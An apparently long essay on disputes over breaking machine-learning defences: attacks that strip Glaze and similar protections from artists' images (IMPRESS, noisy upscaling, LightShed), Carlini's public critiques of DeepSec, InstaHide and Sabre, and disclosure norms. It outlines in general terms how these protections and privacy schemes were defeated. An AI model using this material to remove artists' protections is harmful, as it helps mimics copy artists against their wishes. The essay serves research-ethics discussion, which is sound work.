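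Leaks are the easiest of these to study. Researchers who run a gated release could give each recipient a slightly different copy of the code to make leaks traceable. They could then report how many people applied, how many they refused and how many copies leaked. Nobody seems to have published such figures for attacks on AI defences. If gated code usually became public within a few weeks, gating would do little more than delay publication briefly, and researchers would do better to set a publication date openly.

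## Is a breakable defence better than none? The dispute over Glaze

Since 2023, several groups have published ways to bypass Glaze, the University of Chicago's free tool for artists. Its developers never claimed it would work forever, and they accept that at least one of the attacks works. They and their critics disagree about whether artists are better off with a protection that will eventually fail than with none.

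### Style mimicry and the change Glaze makes

The simplest way to mimic an artist's style is to type the artist's name into an image generator. That works for someone like the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski, because many of his pictures appear in the training data under his name. To copy a lesser-known artist, a mimic fine-tunes the generator, training it a little further on a small set of the artist's pictures. Shan and colleagues describe an early case in which a Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and released the model publicly. According to the Glaze website, artists lose commissions this way, and poor copies that carry their names damage their reputations.

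The artist Karla Ortiz once wished for a tool that would make a generator produce bananas when prompted with Ortiz's name, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*. Glaze instead perturbs an artist's images so that a generator fine-tuned on them produces a different art style. If the the protected images are charcoal portraits, for example, the generator might produce something closer to a Jackson Pollock. Glaze does little for styles that generators already know well, such as Van Gogh's.

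Stronger perturbations are easier to see. More than 92% of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey would post pictures at the strength used in the paper, and almost a third would accept four times that strength, which is plainly visible. The extra strength made little difference in the tests, where artists judged the mimicry a failure 93.3% of the time at the normal setting and 96.1% at the stronger one. The mimic in those tests did not try to remove the perturbation. Artists also judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time when only a quarter of the mimic's training pictures had it, which matters to anyone who posted a lot of work before Glaze existed.

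### The earlier argument over Fawkes

The same laboratory had already built Fawkes, a tool that perturbs photographs of faces. If a company scraped someone's protected photographs and trained a face-recognition system on them, the system was supposed to learn the wrong face and fail to recognise that person later.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (2021) that Fawkes gave its users a false sense of security. A user perturbs a photograph once, before posting it, and the perturbation has to fool every face-recognition system built later. A company that had stored protected photographs could wait for a better model, or run Fawkes itself on faces it already knew and train its system to recognise them despite the perturbation. Radiya-Dixit's group concluded that there could be no arms race, because nobody can strengthen the protection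 on a photograph that has already been copied. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote that paper and later worked on the best-known attack on Glaze, so the two disputes involve many of the same people.

Shan and colleagues tried the retraining attack on Glaze, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88.7% of the time. They explain that a face-recognition system picks one name from a list, so weakening the perturbation slightly may be enough to restore the right name. A generator's output, however, varies continuously, so a weakened perturbation still shows in the picture, and a mimic needs pictures good enough to pass as the artist's. The retraining also made the generator's pictures worse.

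This answers the argument about retraining but not the one about waiting, which Shan and colleagues largely conceded when they wrote that a future countermeasure might leave previously protected art vulnerable.

### The attacks of 2023

Soon after Glaze came out, Spawning reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it had bypassed the protection in under an hour. Spawning collects artists' requests to opt out of AI training, so it was testing a rival approach. It applied Glaze to eight paintings by Salvador Dalí, removed the protection from copies of them, and fine-tuned one generator on each set. It then asked both generators for a painting of a clock. Spawning thought the pictures from the stripped set clearly looked like Dalí's work, but that even those from the protected set had something of his style.

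This was weak evidence, because Spawning judged the results itself, tested only one artist, and didn't train a generator on the unprotected paintings for comparison. Dalí is also so famous that the generator may already have been able to imitate his style. Spawning's point about repeated work has held up better. Protecting one picture took about 20 minutes on a fast laptop, and each new attack would force the developers to update Glaze and artists to protect their pictures again. At that speed, an artist with 500 pictures would need about a week of continuous computing for every new version.

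Shan and colleagues described two other attempts to break Glaze in its first three months. One used a technique that can imitate an artist from a single picture, and the other repeatedly smoothed the pixels. The team reported that Glaze withstood both and that they had not yet seen a successful attack. Spawning had shared its findings with them but didn't publish its method, so readers can't tell whether that method resembled either attempt.

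IMPRESS, which Bochuan Cao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in late 2023, exploits a side effect of the protection. When an image model compresses and rebuilds a protected picture, the picture changes more than an ordinary one would. IMPRESS adjusts the picture until rebuilding changes it no more than it would an ordinary one, on the assumption that this also restores the original style.

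The Glaze team had the attack's code before publication and wrote a reply. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, objected that the original tests concentrated on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles image generators have already learned. When they tried IMPRESS on work by Ortiz and another living artist, Kim Van Deun, the imitations had obvious flaws. IMPRESS also did badly on smooth-surfaced styles such as realism, and it blurred unprotected pictures.

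Their evidence for this was a handful of sample images, without ratings from anyone outside the team. They have a stronger objection to how success was measured by Cao's group, which used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, to check whether each imitation belonged to the right genre. CLIP will still label a very bad cubist painting as cubist, so a mimic could score well with pictures nobody would want. The objection also applies to the original Glaze paper, which used CLIP genres as its second measure of success. The team says it dropped that measure in October 2023.

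In its reply, the team also suggested that Glaze might count as an explicit refusal of permission and as a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. US copyright law prohibits people from circumventing such measures. If a court agreed with the team, a perturbation that anyone could strip off might still be worth adding. Spawning had likewise compared Glaze to an opt-out request.

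### The 2024 user study

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on pictures by ten artists, half historical and half contemporary, and had human judges rate the results. They tried four ways of weakening the protection. The crudest added random noise to the protected pictures before training. Two others added noise and then removed it with a generative model, in one case an upscaler, a tool for enlarging pictures. The fourth was a strengthened version of IMPRESS.

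For each artist, the group gave ten prompts to a generator trained on the treated pictures and to another trained on the artist's unprotected work. Five annotators compared each pair of results and chose which picture was better in quality and which was closer to the artist's style. The success rate is the share of votes for the generator trained on treated pictures. A rate of 50% means the protection did nothing, because the annotators chose the two generators' pictures equally often.

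Noisy upscaling, the best single method, had a median success rate above 40%. The averages for Glaze alone show how much protection remained.

| What annotators judged | Success with no attempt to remove Glaze | Success with the best single method | If Glaze did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 22.2% | 39.4% | 50% |
| Style | about 30% | 41.6% | 50% |

On both measures, the attack closed about three fifths of the gap between Glaze's ordinary performance and having no effect. Each average comes from 500 votes (ten artists, ten prompts and five annotators), so chance alone is unlikely to explain why it fell short of 50%, and Glaze probably still gave some protection on average. But an artist might reasonably see little value in that protection if two people in five preferred the picture made by getting round Glaze. A mimic can also try all four methods and keep the best picture, so the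 results for a single method understate what a patient attacker could do.

Hönig and colleagues used crowd workers as annotators because most of the artists they approached declined to take part. Six months earlier, the Glaze team had argued in its reply to IMPRESS that such workers often lack the expertise to judge mimicry. Untrained judges who miss subtle flaws would push the results towards 50% and make the attack look stronger. But these workers noticed the damage when nobody had tried to remove Glaze, so they weren't choosing at random.

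The right choice of judges depends on the harm. Several artists in Shan and colleagues' survey said they could spot differences between originals and imitations up close but doubted that the public would notice. If an artist is losing commissions to imitations, the customers' opinion matters more than another artist's. Shan and colleagues' raters also had a limitation, since most came from the community the tool was built to protect, and some were already worried about their jobs.

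Ten artists are also too few to show which styles are most at risk, and the main results concern Glaze 1.1, which the Glaze team had replaced by the time the study came out.

### The Glaze 2.1 reply

In a note on its website, the Glaze Project thanked Hönig and colleagues for telling it about their noisy upscaling attack before publication, and confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1.1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It compared the attack to firing many small pellets at a picture and letting a generator fill in the holes. As the attack removes more of Glaze, it also removes more of the artist's detail, so it does the most damage to faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures.

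This loss of detail is why the attack works best on flat, smooth pictures. The Glaze team had found the reverse for IMPRESS, which struggled with smooth surfaces. A mimic can choose the attack that suits the picture, so an artist can't count on either kind of style being safe.

The team released Glaze 2.1 on the day of the note, with what it called short-term tweaks, and promised a stronger update later. As evidence that 2.1 held up better, the team offered sample images in the note from its own tests, some of which used the attackers' code. Results varied between pictures, and the samples don't provide a success rate to compare with those in the table.

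### LightShed and the attacks of 2026

Noisy upscaling works against small perturbations in general, whereas LightShed, from 2025, learns to recognise the perturbations that particular tools add. Foerster and colleagues say that LightShed also works against Glaze, but its 99.98% detection rate is only for NightShade, in a test where it raised no false alarms on unprotected pictures.

The same detector could help artists who only want companies to leave their work alone, because a company could treat the perturbation as a refusal and drop every protected picture from its training set. But the company could equally clean the pictures and train on them.

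The LightShed team releases its code only on request, but Hönig's group posted its code publicly, with instructions for running it on one's own images. Both groups say they want to warn artists. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that creatives must know they are still at risk, and TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) described Glaze and NightShade as offering "only a false sense of protection".

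The attackers disagree about what should come next. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, called the work a chance to "co-evolve defenses" and wants tools that can withstand advanced attackers. Hönig and colleagues urge people to develop alternatives to perturbations, a position closer to Radiya-Dixit's view that this arms race can't be won.

The 2026 results mostly support the pessimists. Pleimling and colleagues removed protections with ordinary image-editing models and found that larger and newer models did it better. In their user study on Mist, the method also beat LightShed. They suggested hiding perturbations in a picture's coarse features, but when they examined a watermark that works this way, cropping 0.7% of the picture destroyed it.

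*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that another removal method, EditorClean, makes style mimicry possible again. Its style test covered only three artists and used CLIP genres, a measure the Glaze team had abandoned, so it adds little evidence about the quality of the imitations.

Hönig and colleagues had pointed out that artists can't check how vulnerable their own work is. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026) tries to predict how well a perturbation will protect a particular artist's portfolio, using 98 artworks and six protection methods (Glaze isn't among them). The main experiments assume that the mimic doesn't try to remove the perturbation, so a good score is much weaker evidence of protection against a mimic who does.

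### Where the two sides disagree

Hönig and colleagues argue against relying on these tools because an artist can't add new protection to copies that other people already hold, and because false confidence leads artists to expose more of their work. Pleimling and colleagues share the first concern, writing that a defender has only one chance to protect a picture.

The Glaze Project took the 2024 paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none and that nobody should release it. This paraphrase goes further than the warning in the paper's abstract that perturbations can't reliably protect artists. The team replied that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are all imperfect but useful. It added that artists suffer real harm every day, and that most of them know this is a continuing battle and will update the tool and protect their pictures again when an attack appears.

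The comparison with spam filters holds only for pictures that a mimic has not yet saved. When a filter misses a message, the recipient deletes it, and an update protects later mail. An update to Glaze likewise protects new pictures, and an artist can replace the old ones on a website so that anyone who copies them afterwards gets the stronger version, but the update does not change copies saved earlier.

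Shan and colleagues hoped that new work would gradually dilute the old. If an artist has $M$ unprotected pictures online and adds $Y$ protected ones a year, the protected share after $t$ years is

$$\frac{tY}{M+tY}$$

More than 40% of the artists with work already online expected to post more than a quarter of that amount in new work over the next year. If an artist posts exactly a quarter and protects all of it with Glaze, the protected share of their online work reaches 20% after one year and 25% after 16 months. With 25% of the work protected, artists still judged the mimicry a failure 87.2% of the time.

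Breaking the current version sets this process back, because a mimic who knows the attack can treat the protected pictures almost like unprotected ones. Noisy upscaling and LightShed appeared about a year apart. At that rate, the artist in this example would never reach 25% under an unbroken version by adding new work alone. Re-protecting the old pictures would help against anyone who collects them later, but it would take a lot of computing at the speed Spawning measured. A mimic could also train only on the older pictures, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge for established artists.

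### Do artists post more because they feel protected?

The argument about false confidence depends on what artists would do without the tool. Let $k$ be the number of artists with enough work online to copy when the tool exists, divided by the number there would be without it. Let $s$ be the share of would-be mimics who get past the tool. If other things stay the same, the tool reduces mimicry overall when

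$$k \times s < 1$$

If half of mimics get past the tool, it makes things worse only if it more than doubles the number of exposed artists. If 90% get past it, an increase of just over 11% is enough.

Shan and colleagues' survey gives a rough ceiling for $k$. If the 53% of online artists who expected to post less or take work down would all have taken all their work offline, and Glaze persuaded every one of them to stay, $k$ would be 1/0.47, or about 2.1. The tool would then have to stop about 53% of mimics to do more good than harm. $k$ is probably much lower, because many of these artists meant only to post less and some wouldn't have carried out their plan.

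Posting another picture also adds little risk for an artist who already has 300 online, since about 20 are enough for a mimic. False confidence matters most for students and others who have posted almost nothing, and for established artists about to reveal a new style.

Artists also post because it brings in work. Of those who expected to cut back, 55% thought this would significantly affect their careers. An expert quoted by Fast Company Middle East said it was impractical to tell artists to stay offline because their livelihoods depend on being there. An artist who understands that Glaze may fail and posts anyway may be acting reasonably, and the critics' argument holds only if artists overestimate the protection.

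The evidence on what artists believe is mixed. Besides its general warning, the Glaze website links to the papers on IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, but its list of known attacks omits LightShed. According to the same page, cropping, compressing or adding noise to a picture won't break Glaze. That may well be true of noise alone, but noisy upscaling starts by adding noise. An artist could read the whole page and still be too confident in Glaze.

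Demand for Glaze rose sharply in June 2024, the month the attack became public. Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next* reported hundreds of requests a day for WebGlaze and waits of weeks or months. The article linked the demand to platforms claiming rights to train AI on people's pictures. Artists may have known about the attack and wanted some protection anyway, as the Glaze team would expect, or they may not have heard of it. None of this shows whether the artists who got access then posted more.

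Researchers could have used the waiting list to test whether Glaze affected how much artists posted, by comparing artists who had received an invitation with those still waiting. The order wasn't quite random, because anyone who sent a follow-up message went to the back of the queue. Some of those waiting could also have used the desktop program. The comparison would still have been better evidence than asking artists what they intend to do.

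### Does the extra effort deter mimics?

In both sides' experiments, Glaze hampered mimics who didn't try to remove it. Shan and colleagues uploaded protected pictures to scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a generator on a customer's images, and artists rated the protection successful 92.1% of the time. Hönig and colleagues found weaker protection, but the imitations still won only 22.2% of votes on quality when nobody tried to bypass Glaze. If most mimics are hobbyists who upload whatever they find, a breakable tool could prevent a lot of copying.

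It is hard to estimate how many mimics would bother to get around Glaze, but doing so now takes much less effort. Spawning needed most of an hour and people who knew how to work with image models. By 2024, a mimic with some programming skill could follow instructions on a public page. Pleimling and colleagues describe their 2026 method as easy for a low-skilled attacker. Some mimics might soon remove the protection by accident if they tidy up pictures in an editor before training.

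Researchers could study this using the online marketplace where people share customised image models. They could compare how many models imitate artists who use Glaze with how many imitate similar artists who don't, and have people judge how good the imitations are. Artists may be more likely to adopt Glaze after being copied, so the comparison should start from the date each artist first used it.

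### Did misuse rise after the attacks came out?

The critics could have harmed the artists they wanted to warn by giving mimics a method they wouldn't otherwise have had. The Glaze team's tests show what noisy upscaling can do to a protected picture, but neither the 2024 study nor the team's reply to it counted how often people used the attack.

Even a good count would be hard to interpret. If mimicry of Glaze users stayed level after Hönig's group released its code, the Glaze team could say that ordinary mimics don't bother to use such code, so the tool was still deterring them. A critic could answer that mimics didn't need the code because they were already getting past Glaze or copying artists from older, unprotected pictures. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know which pictures the mimics trained on. If successful imitations came mainly from artists' unprotected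 work before the release and from protected work afterwards, publishing the code probably helped mimics.

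## How researchers speak in public about defences they break

Before publishing, researchers who break a defence often send its authors a draft, offer the attack code and ask for corrections. They then publish whether or not the authors agree and, unlike in coordinated disclosure, don't wait for a fix. The field has no similar custom for describing the broken work to everyone else, and several of its public disputes began with such descriptions.

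### Writing to the authors first

Before submitting their 2020 paper, Tramèr and colleagues offered code or adversarial examples to the teams that had built the thirteen broken defences, so that each team could check the results itself. All but one team agreed that the attacks worked.

That is a high level of agreement from people who have just learned that their published results are wrong. The offer of evidence probably helped, since an author who can see the original model fail on an altered picture has little left to dispute. The wording may have helped too. Tramèr's group presented its paper as a study of how authors test defences, and acknowledged that some versions of the same ideas might still improve robustness. The paper also covered thirteen defences, so no single team became the example of bad work.

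Attackers also need corrections from the people whose defences they break, because attacks have bugs. Stanislav Fort and a co-author proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that classifies noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of the network. The first report of a successful attack on it was faulty. The attack ran in stages, and its code measured each stage's changes against the previous stage's result instead of the original picture. With a limit of 8 levels per pixel, three stages could therefore change a pixel by 24 levels. The final perturbations were ten times larger than the defence allowed.

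Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) announced a mistake in their attack at the top of the new version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, above the abstract, and thanked Fort for finding it. The corrected attack still cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on one standard set of small photographs and from 48% to 14% on another. They also described the simple precaution of saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a program independent of the attack.

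Zhang and colleagues called the robustness claim overstated but praised the underlying ideas for other uses, such as generating images. They thanked Fort for comments on the write-up but didn't record whether Fort accepted the final figures. The exchange made the attack more credible because Fort, who had the most reason to find fault with it, had already done so.

### DeepSec, 2019

In 2019 Ling and colleagues published a paper on DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences. They had reimplemented many published methods in one system and measured them against each other. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) called the paper's goals laudable and its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading".

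Carlini objected mainly that Ling's group had prepared adversarial examples on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones. An attacker with access to a defended model would attack that model directly. Ling's group had described the tests as "white-box", meaning the attacker can see inside the model, but an attacker who only replays ready-made examples doesn't need to see inside the defended model.

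Ling's group also averaged each defence's results over all the attacks. Suppose a defence keeps 90% accuracy against each of nine attacks and 0% against a tenth. Its average is 81%, but an attacker who picks the tenth attack always succeeds.

At least one comparison ranked two attacks in the wrong order. Against one defence, a one-step attack called LLC fooled the model about 52 times, while ILLC, its stronger, repeated version, fooled it 163 times. Yet the success rates were given as 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, because the LLC figure covered only the 134 pictures (out of 1,000) that had already fooled the undefended model, while the ILLC figure covered all 1,000.

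Carlini checked four attacks and one defence in the DeepSec platform and found at least one serious flaw in each. One standard attack succeeded 30.4% of the time in DeepSec's version and 66% in his own, on the same model. When he ran DeepSec's version 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If two attacks both vary that much, the difference between single runs of each has a standard deviation of nearly ten points, so many of the differences in DeepSec's tables could be due to chance.

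DeepSec replied in a thread that Carlini (2019) had opened on the project's GitHub page. It argued that nobody can prove that any given adaptive attack is the best one, and that such attacks might be a separate line of research. It added that users who wanted adaptive attacks could run them on most of the defended models by swapping one model file for another. On 16 March Carlini answered that the two sides disagreed fundamentally about security testing and that a GitHub thread wasn't going to resolve this.

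DeepSec faced a real difficulty, because a platform that compares defences has to treat them all alike, and an attack tailored to one defence can't provide a common measure. But Carlini was also asking DeepSec to run the same standard attack directly on every defended model. That would have treated the defences alike too, and by the DeepSec team's own account it took little more than a change of file.

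Carlini advised readers to disregard DeepSec's main results except as evidence of how well adversarial examples transfer between models. His verdict on the paper was harsh, but he made no accusations about its authors. He also presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DeepSec appeared, so it could reach the audience most likely to have trusted the original.

### InstaHide, 2020

InstaHide was an attempt to let hospitals and others train a shared model without revealing their pictures. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, mix each private picture with several others and then flip the sign of each pixel value at random:

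$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k)$$

Here $x_1$ is the private picture, the other $x$'s are the pictures mixed into it, and the $\lambda$'s are random weights. $\sigma$ is a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s, one for each pixel, and $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The paper calls this encryption and compares the random choices to a one-time secret key. The researchers also released a challenge of 5,000 encryptions made from 100 private pictures and invited people to recover the originals.

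Carlini and several colleagues broke InstaHide. In early December, Bell Labs awarded InstaHide second place, worth $50,000, in its annual prize. Carlini (2020) called the award "a grave error" in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*. He also included a chronology of the contacts between his team and InstaHide's, which he extended after publication.

| Date in 2020 | Event, as Carlini tells it |
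|---|---|
| 3 November | Carlini's team sends the InstaHide authors a draft of its attack paper |
| 8 and 10 November | The team sends a solution to the challenge, then the code |
| 11 and 12 November | The authors publish a blog post about the attack and ask the team questions |
| 18 November | The team asks about its challenge entry and gets no reply |
| 30 November | The team files a bug report and gets no reply |
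| 3 December | The team sends a second, more general solution and hears back the next day |
| 5 December | Carlini publishes his post |
| 6 December | Carlini adds that the authors have now listed the team's solution |
| 7 December | Carlini adds that the authors had told the prize committee about the attack |

Carlini had planned to say nothing publicly beyond the attack paper until he watched the award ceremony. The Bell Labs researcher presenting the prize admitted to not understanding how InstaHide was secure, but said that "it works nonetheless". Carlini had stayed quiet in 2013 after breaking kBouncer, a defence that had won $200,000 from Microsoft. That break had taken some new research, and Microsoft had awarded the prize before anyone published an attack.

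#### Had the authors ever claimed strong security?

Sanjeev Arora, the senior author, wrote in the November blog post that InstaHide was never intended to be mission-critical encryption like RSA. Carlini called this moving the goalposts. He said the paper had never mentioned this limit and that the authors stated it only after his team broke the scheme.

In a later version of the paper, Huang and colleagues say they didn't design InstaHide to be as secure as RSA. But that version also mentions the attack, so it doesn't show what they had told readers before the attack. They also kept the abstract's claim that, according to their theoretical analysis, a successful attacker must solve "a difficult computational problem". A hospital reading that abstract could reasonably have expected serious protection.

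Zhao Song, one of the authors, told Princeton's news office that security is a matter of degree, and that the question is how quickly someone can break a system and what happens then (Schultz (2020), in *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*). By that standard, the price of the attack matters most. Carlini put it at about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which costs less than $20 to rent, or 20 cents for each of the 100 private pictures. Arora's post called this "not yet a cost-effective attack in the intended settings", but 20 cents a picture would hardly deter someone who wanted medical scans.

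The authors had a better argument about scope. The challenge gave attackers 50 encryptions of every picture, but the authors said someone could train a useful model while releasing far fewer. By their account, Carlini's team agreed that the attack probably wouldn't work in one such setting. If so, Carlini's flat statement that InstaHide offers no privacy was broader than his team's results.

Carlini also complained that InstaHide had no security parameter, a setting that a user can raise to make a scheme harder to break. Huang and colleagues had suggested something like one when they conjectured, but didn't prove, that mixing in pictures from a larger public collection would improve security.

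#### The accusation of complexity for show

Randomly flipping the signs of a list of numbers hides the signs but not the sizes. Carlini pointed out that the defence could have discarded the signs and released only the sizes, with the same effect on privacy. A photograph of a cat looks like static after random flipping, but it is still recognisable when shown as sizes alone. He concluded that the flipping had been added to make a weak idea look like a perfect cipher.

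The flipping also created a second weakness. The challenge used an ordinary random-number generator. Carlini's team worked out its internal state for about $4 of computing and then undid the flips.

In the later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues agree that random flipping amounts to keeping only the sizes, but say they prefer to describe it as flipping because that is more useful for planned extensions of the method. The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about why Huang and colleagues chose that description, a motive outsiders can't check.

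The public record of the challenge is much calmer in tone than the post. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) list three successful entries by Carlini's team, which scored between 0.79 and 0.98 on a measure of similarity where 1 means identical. They note that the highest-scoring attack exploited a bug in the challenge rather than InstaHide itself, and they thank Carlini for helpful discussions.

### Sabre and the solid grey picture, 2024

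In May 2024 Carlini published a post about a defence that S&P had accepted for that month's conference. He didn't name the defence there, but the full title of his technical paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), identifies it as Sabre. He began the post with an argument that anyone can check without running code.

MNIST is a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Sabre's authors reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.5. Let $g$ be a solid grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5. For any picture $x$,

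$$\max_i |x_i - g_i| = \max_i |x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5$$

A black pixel has to rise by 0.5 to reach grey, a white one has to fall by 0.5, and every other pixel needs a smaller change. So the attacker may turn any digit into the same grey picture. The classifier then gets an identical input every time and can't know which digit it started as. If it always answers "7", it is right only when the digit was a 7. Writing $y$ for the correct digit,

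$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \max_{c}\ \Pr(y = c) \approx 10\%$$

The limit is slightly above 10% if some digits are more common than others. No classifier can beat it, so an accuracy of 60% means that the attack in the test was too weak.

The argument doesn't work for smaller changes. At 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so the digit stays visible. The impossible figure showed that the Sabre paper's test was faulty, but not whether the defence gave some protection at ordinary limits.

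Another figure also pointed to a faulty test. The Sabre paper reported 83% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 94% under attack. Carlini relays the researchers' explanation that the defence removes noise and so improves accuracy. But an attacker can hold accuracy to 83% by leaving the pictures unaltered, so the attack in the test was weaker than no attack at all.

#### Three changes of one line

Carlini used the code to resolve what the grey picture had left unclear. One step of the attack used a rough approximation of the defence's gradient instead of the real one. He changed the single line that introduced the approximation, and accuracy fell to 0%.

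The Sabre team replied that their first code release was incomplete, and sent a new version with an extra rounding step. Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, so the attack needed a substitute gradient. Carlini added one, again by changing one line, and broke the defence a second time.

The published paper didn't describe the rounding step. According to Carlini, the authors said that it wasn't fundamental to the method and that conference papers are short. He answered that if the step was unnecessary, the defence was insecure without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have included it. The omission wasn't necessarily dishonest, since rounding can look like routine engineering to the people who wrote it, but it meant that nobody could have rebuilt the defence properly from the paper.

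After the second break, the authors told Carlini that the code needed a further fix to work on colour photographs. Over six weeks he emailed them six times asking for the code, a description or the relevant passage in the paper, and got none of these. He then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but several exchanges with them produced no result. He published on 6 May, two weeks before the conference.

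The new code arrived about three weeks later, with about 300 lines of changes. Carlini broke it by disabling one line and added the result to his post, as he had promised. By then he was tired of the affair and thought there was nothing new to learn from it.

### Ben Zhao and Carlini on motives

The June 2024 exchange between Ben Zhao and Carlini was more about people than code. Somebody forwarded Carlini messages Zhao had written on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. Carlini wrote that Zhao doubted he cared about people or about improving security, and had said much the same a year earlier. Carlini reproduced the remarks without the surrounding conversation, so readers of his post can't tell what prompted them.

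Zhao's Glaze team sounded quite different in its formal note on the attack that Carlini helped write. It was polite even where it disagreed with the attackers, writing, "Respectfully, we believe the authors perhaps underestimate artists' resilience". The note is the better guide to the team's considered position, since people write more loosely in a chat than in a statement to users.

Carlini answered that someone can enjoy breaking things and still work to limit the damage, and he went through his past disclosures to show that he had. He also suggested that Zhao was motivated by unhappiness that Carlini had broken several of his group's defences, though neither man could prove the other's motives.

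Carlini's motives didn't matter for the main technical question, since Zhao's own team had reproduced the attack. An attacker's priorities can matter for choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as whether to release code that strips the protection from pictures artists have already posted. Artists may reasonably want to know that the person making that choice has thought about them. But Carlini had argued that each day of delay would lead more artists to rely on the tool, and people can judge that reason for publishing quickly without knowing whether he enjoys his work.

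Carlini felt entitled to name Zhao because Zhao is a tenured full professor. He applied a similar rule to InstaHide. When criticising the blog post, he named Arora, a senior professor, but he did not name the first author, an early-career doctoral student whom he praised for careful experiments and exemplary code. He named nobody in the Sabre post.

### What going public achieved

Carlini doesn't think every broken defence deserves a public rebuke. In 2020 he wrote that he wasn't worried about the many flawed papers that appear online but that no conference accepts. But DeepSec, InstaHide and Sabre had all won approval from a leading conference or a prize committee, which outsiders tend to take as a sign that somebody has checked the work.

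Private contact had also stalled in two of the three cases. InstaHide listed the team's solution within a day of Carlini's post, after leaving two messages unanswered in November. But InstaHide had replied to him the day before the post, so it may have been about to list the solution anyway. Sabre sent its code three weeks after the post, having sent none during six weeks of emails. Publicity may have hurried the release, or the work may have been finished by then.

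Public criticism did less to change other people's minds. Princeton published its article about the Bell Labs prize on 22 December, more than two weeks after Carlini's post. Schultz quoted the authors' warning that InstaHide might not resist every attack, but didn't mention that somebody had already broken the challenge.

S&P's reviewers don't seem to have learned much either. Ling and colleagues had tested changes of 0.5 or more to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Carlini explained in his 2019 critique that such an attacker can turn any picture solid grey. In 2023 the same conference accepted a paper claiming that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5, even though a change of 1 is enough to replace any picture with any other. Sabre followed a year later. Reviewers change from year to year, so a poster in 2019 may never have reached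 the reviewers who needed it in 2023.

Carlini wrote the Sabre post partly to teach reviewers the argument, and offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to breaking the next such defence at a top security conference. He has broken more than 30 published defences and led the criticism in all three disputes, so it is hard to tell how much these cases reflect the field's habits rather than his own style. A wider group of critics would make it harder for an author to dismiss an attack as a personal grudge.

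### What public criticism costs

Several people whom Carlini respects tried to talk him out of writing about Sabre, and he accepted that there might have been a more productive approach. He also felt bad about criticising volunteer reviewers. The researchers he criticises have more to lose than Carlini, who worked for Google throughout these disputes. A post by someone so well known may be the first thing a future employer finds about a student's paper. Leaving out the student's name helps only a little, because anyone can look up who wrote InstaHide.

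Praise helps more, since a student could show an employer Carlini's paragraph commending the InstaHide experiments. Blaming the senior author for the claims also makes sense if that person approved them, but outsiders rarely know who wrote which sentence of a paper.

Mistakes in a public critique are hard to undo. In the first version of his InstaHide post, Carlini complained that the InstaHide team hadn't withdrawn from the Bell Labs prize after seeing his team's attack. Readers could easily have inferred that the judges didn't know about the attack. Two days later he added that the InstaHide team had told the committee, which had made the award anyway. This cleared the team of any suspicion of hiding the attack and made Bell Labs responsible for the decision. But the correction is in brackets deep in a long post, the title and the phrase "a grave error" stayed as they were, and anyone who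 read only the first version would have kept the wrong impression.

Zhang and colleagues handled their mistake better by disclosing it where every new reader would see it. Fort could also find their error by examining the attack, whereas testing could not have revealed what the InstaHide authors had told a prize committee. An email to them before publication might have. Attackers already send authors a draft of the technical paper, and sending the blog post as well would take little extra effort. The authors would need only a few days to correct statements about what they had said and done, not a veto.

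The most worrying possibility is that public criticism will lead researchers to stop working on defences, or stop sharing them. DeepSec, InstaHide and Sabre all released code, and Carlini used it against each of them. A cautious research group could decide it is safer to release nothing, although Carlini's post also criticised InstaHide for its long delay in publishing its challenge. Nobody seems to have measured whether public criticism has this effect. One could compare how often researchers release code with their next paper after a harsh public critique and after a private message.

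## What security and machine-learning conferences require of authors

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where a programme committee of researchers reviews submissions and chooses which to accept. A committee can therefore make a custom, such as warning a system's owner before publication, a condition of acceptance. The leading security conferences have done so mainly since 2021, and they still change the rules from year to year.

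### The Menlo Report

Most of these rules draw on *The Menlo Report* (2012), a set of ethical guidelines for research on computers and networks, which the US Department of Homeland Security published. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research. A group of computer scientists, government funders and lawyers produced it, according to Finn and Shilton (2023), in *Ethics governance development*. It has four principles:

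- Respect for persons: get people's informed consent, and consider those whom the work affects indirectly.
- Beneficence: weigh probable harm against likely benefit, and design the study to reduce the harm.
- Justice: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: obey the law, and be open about what the research did.

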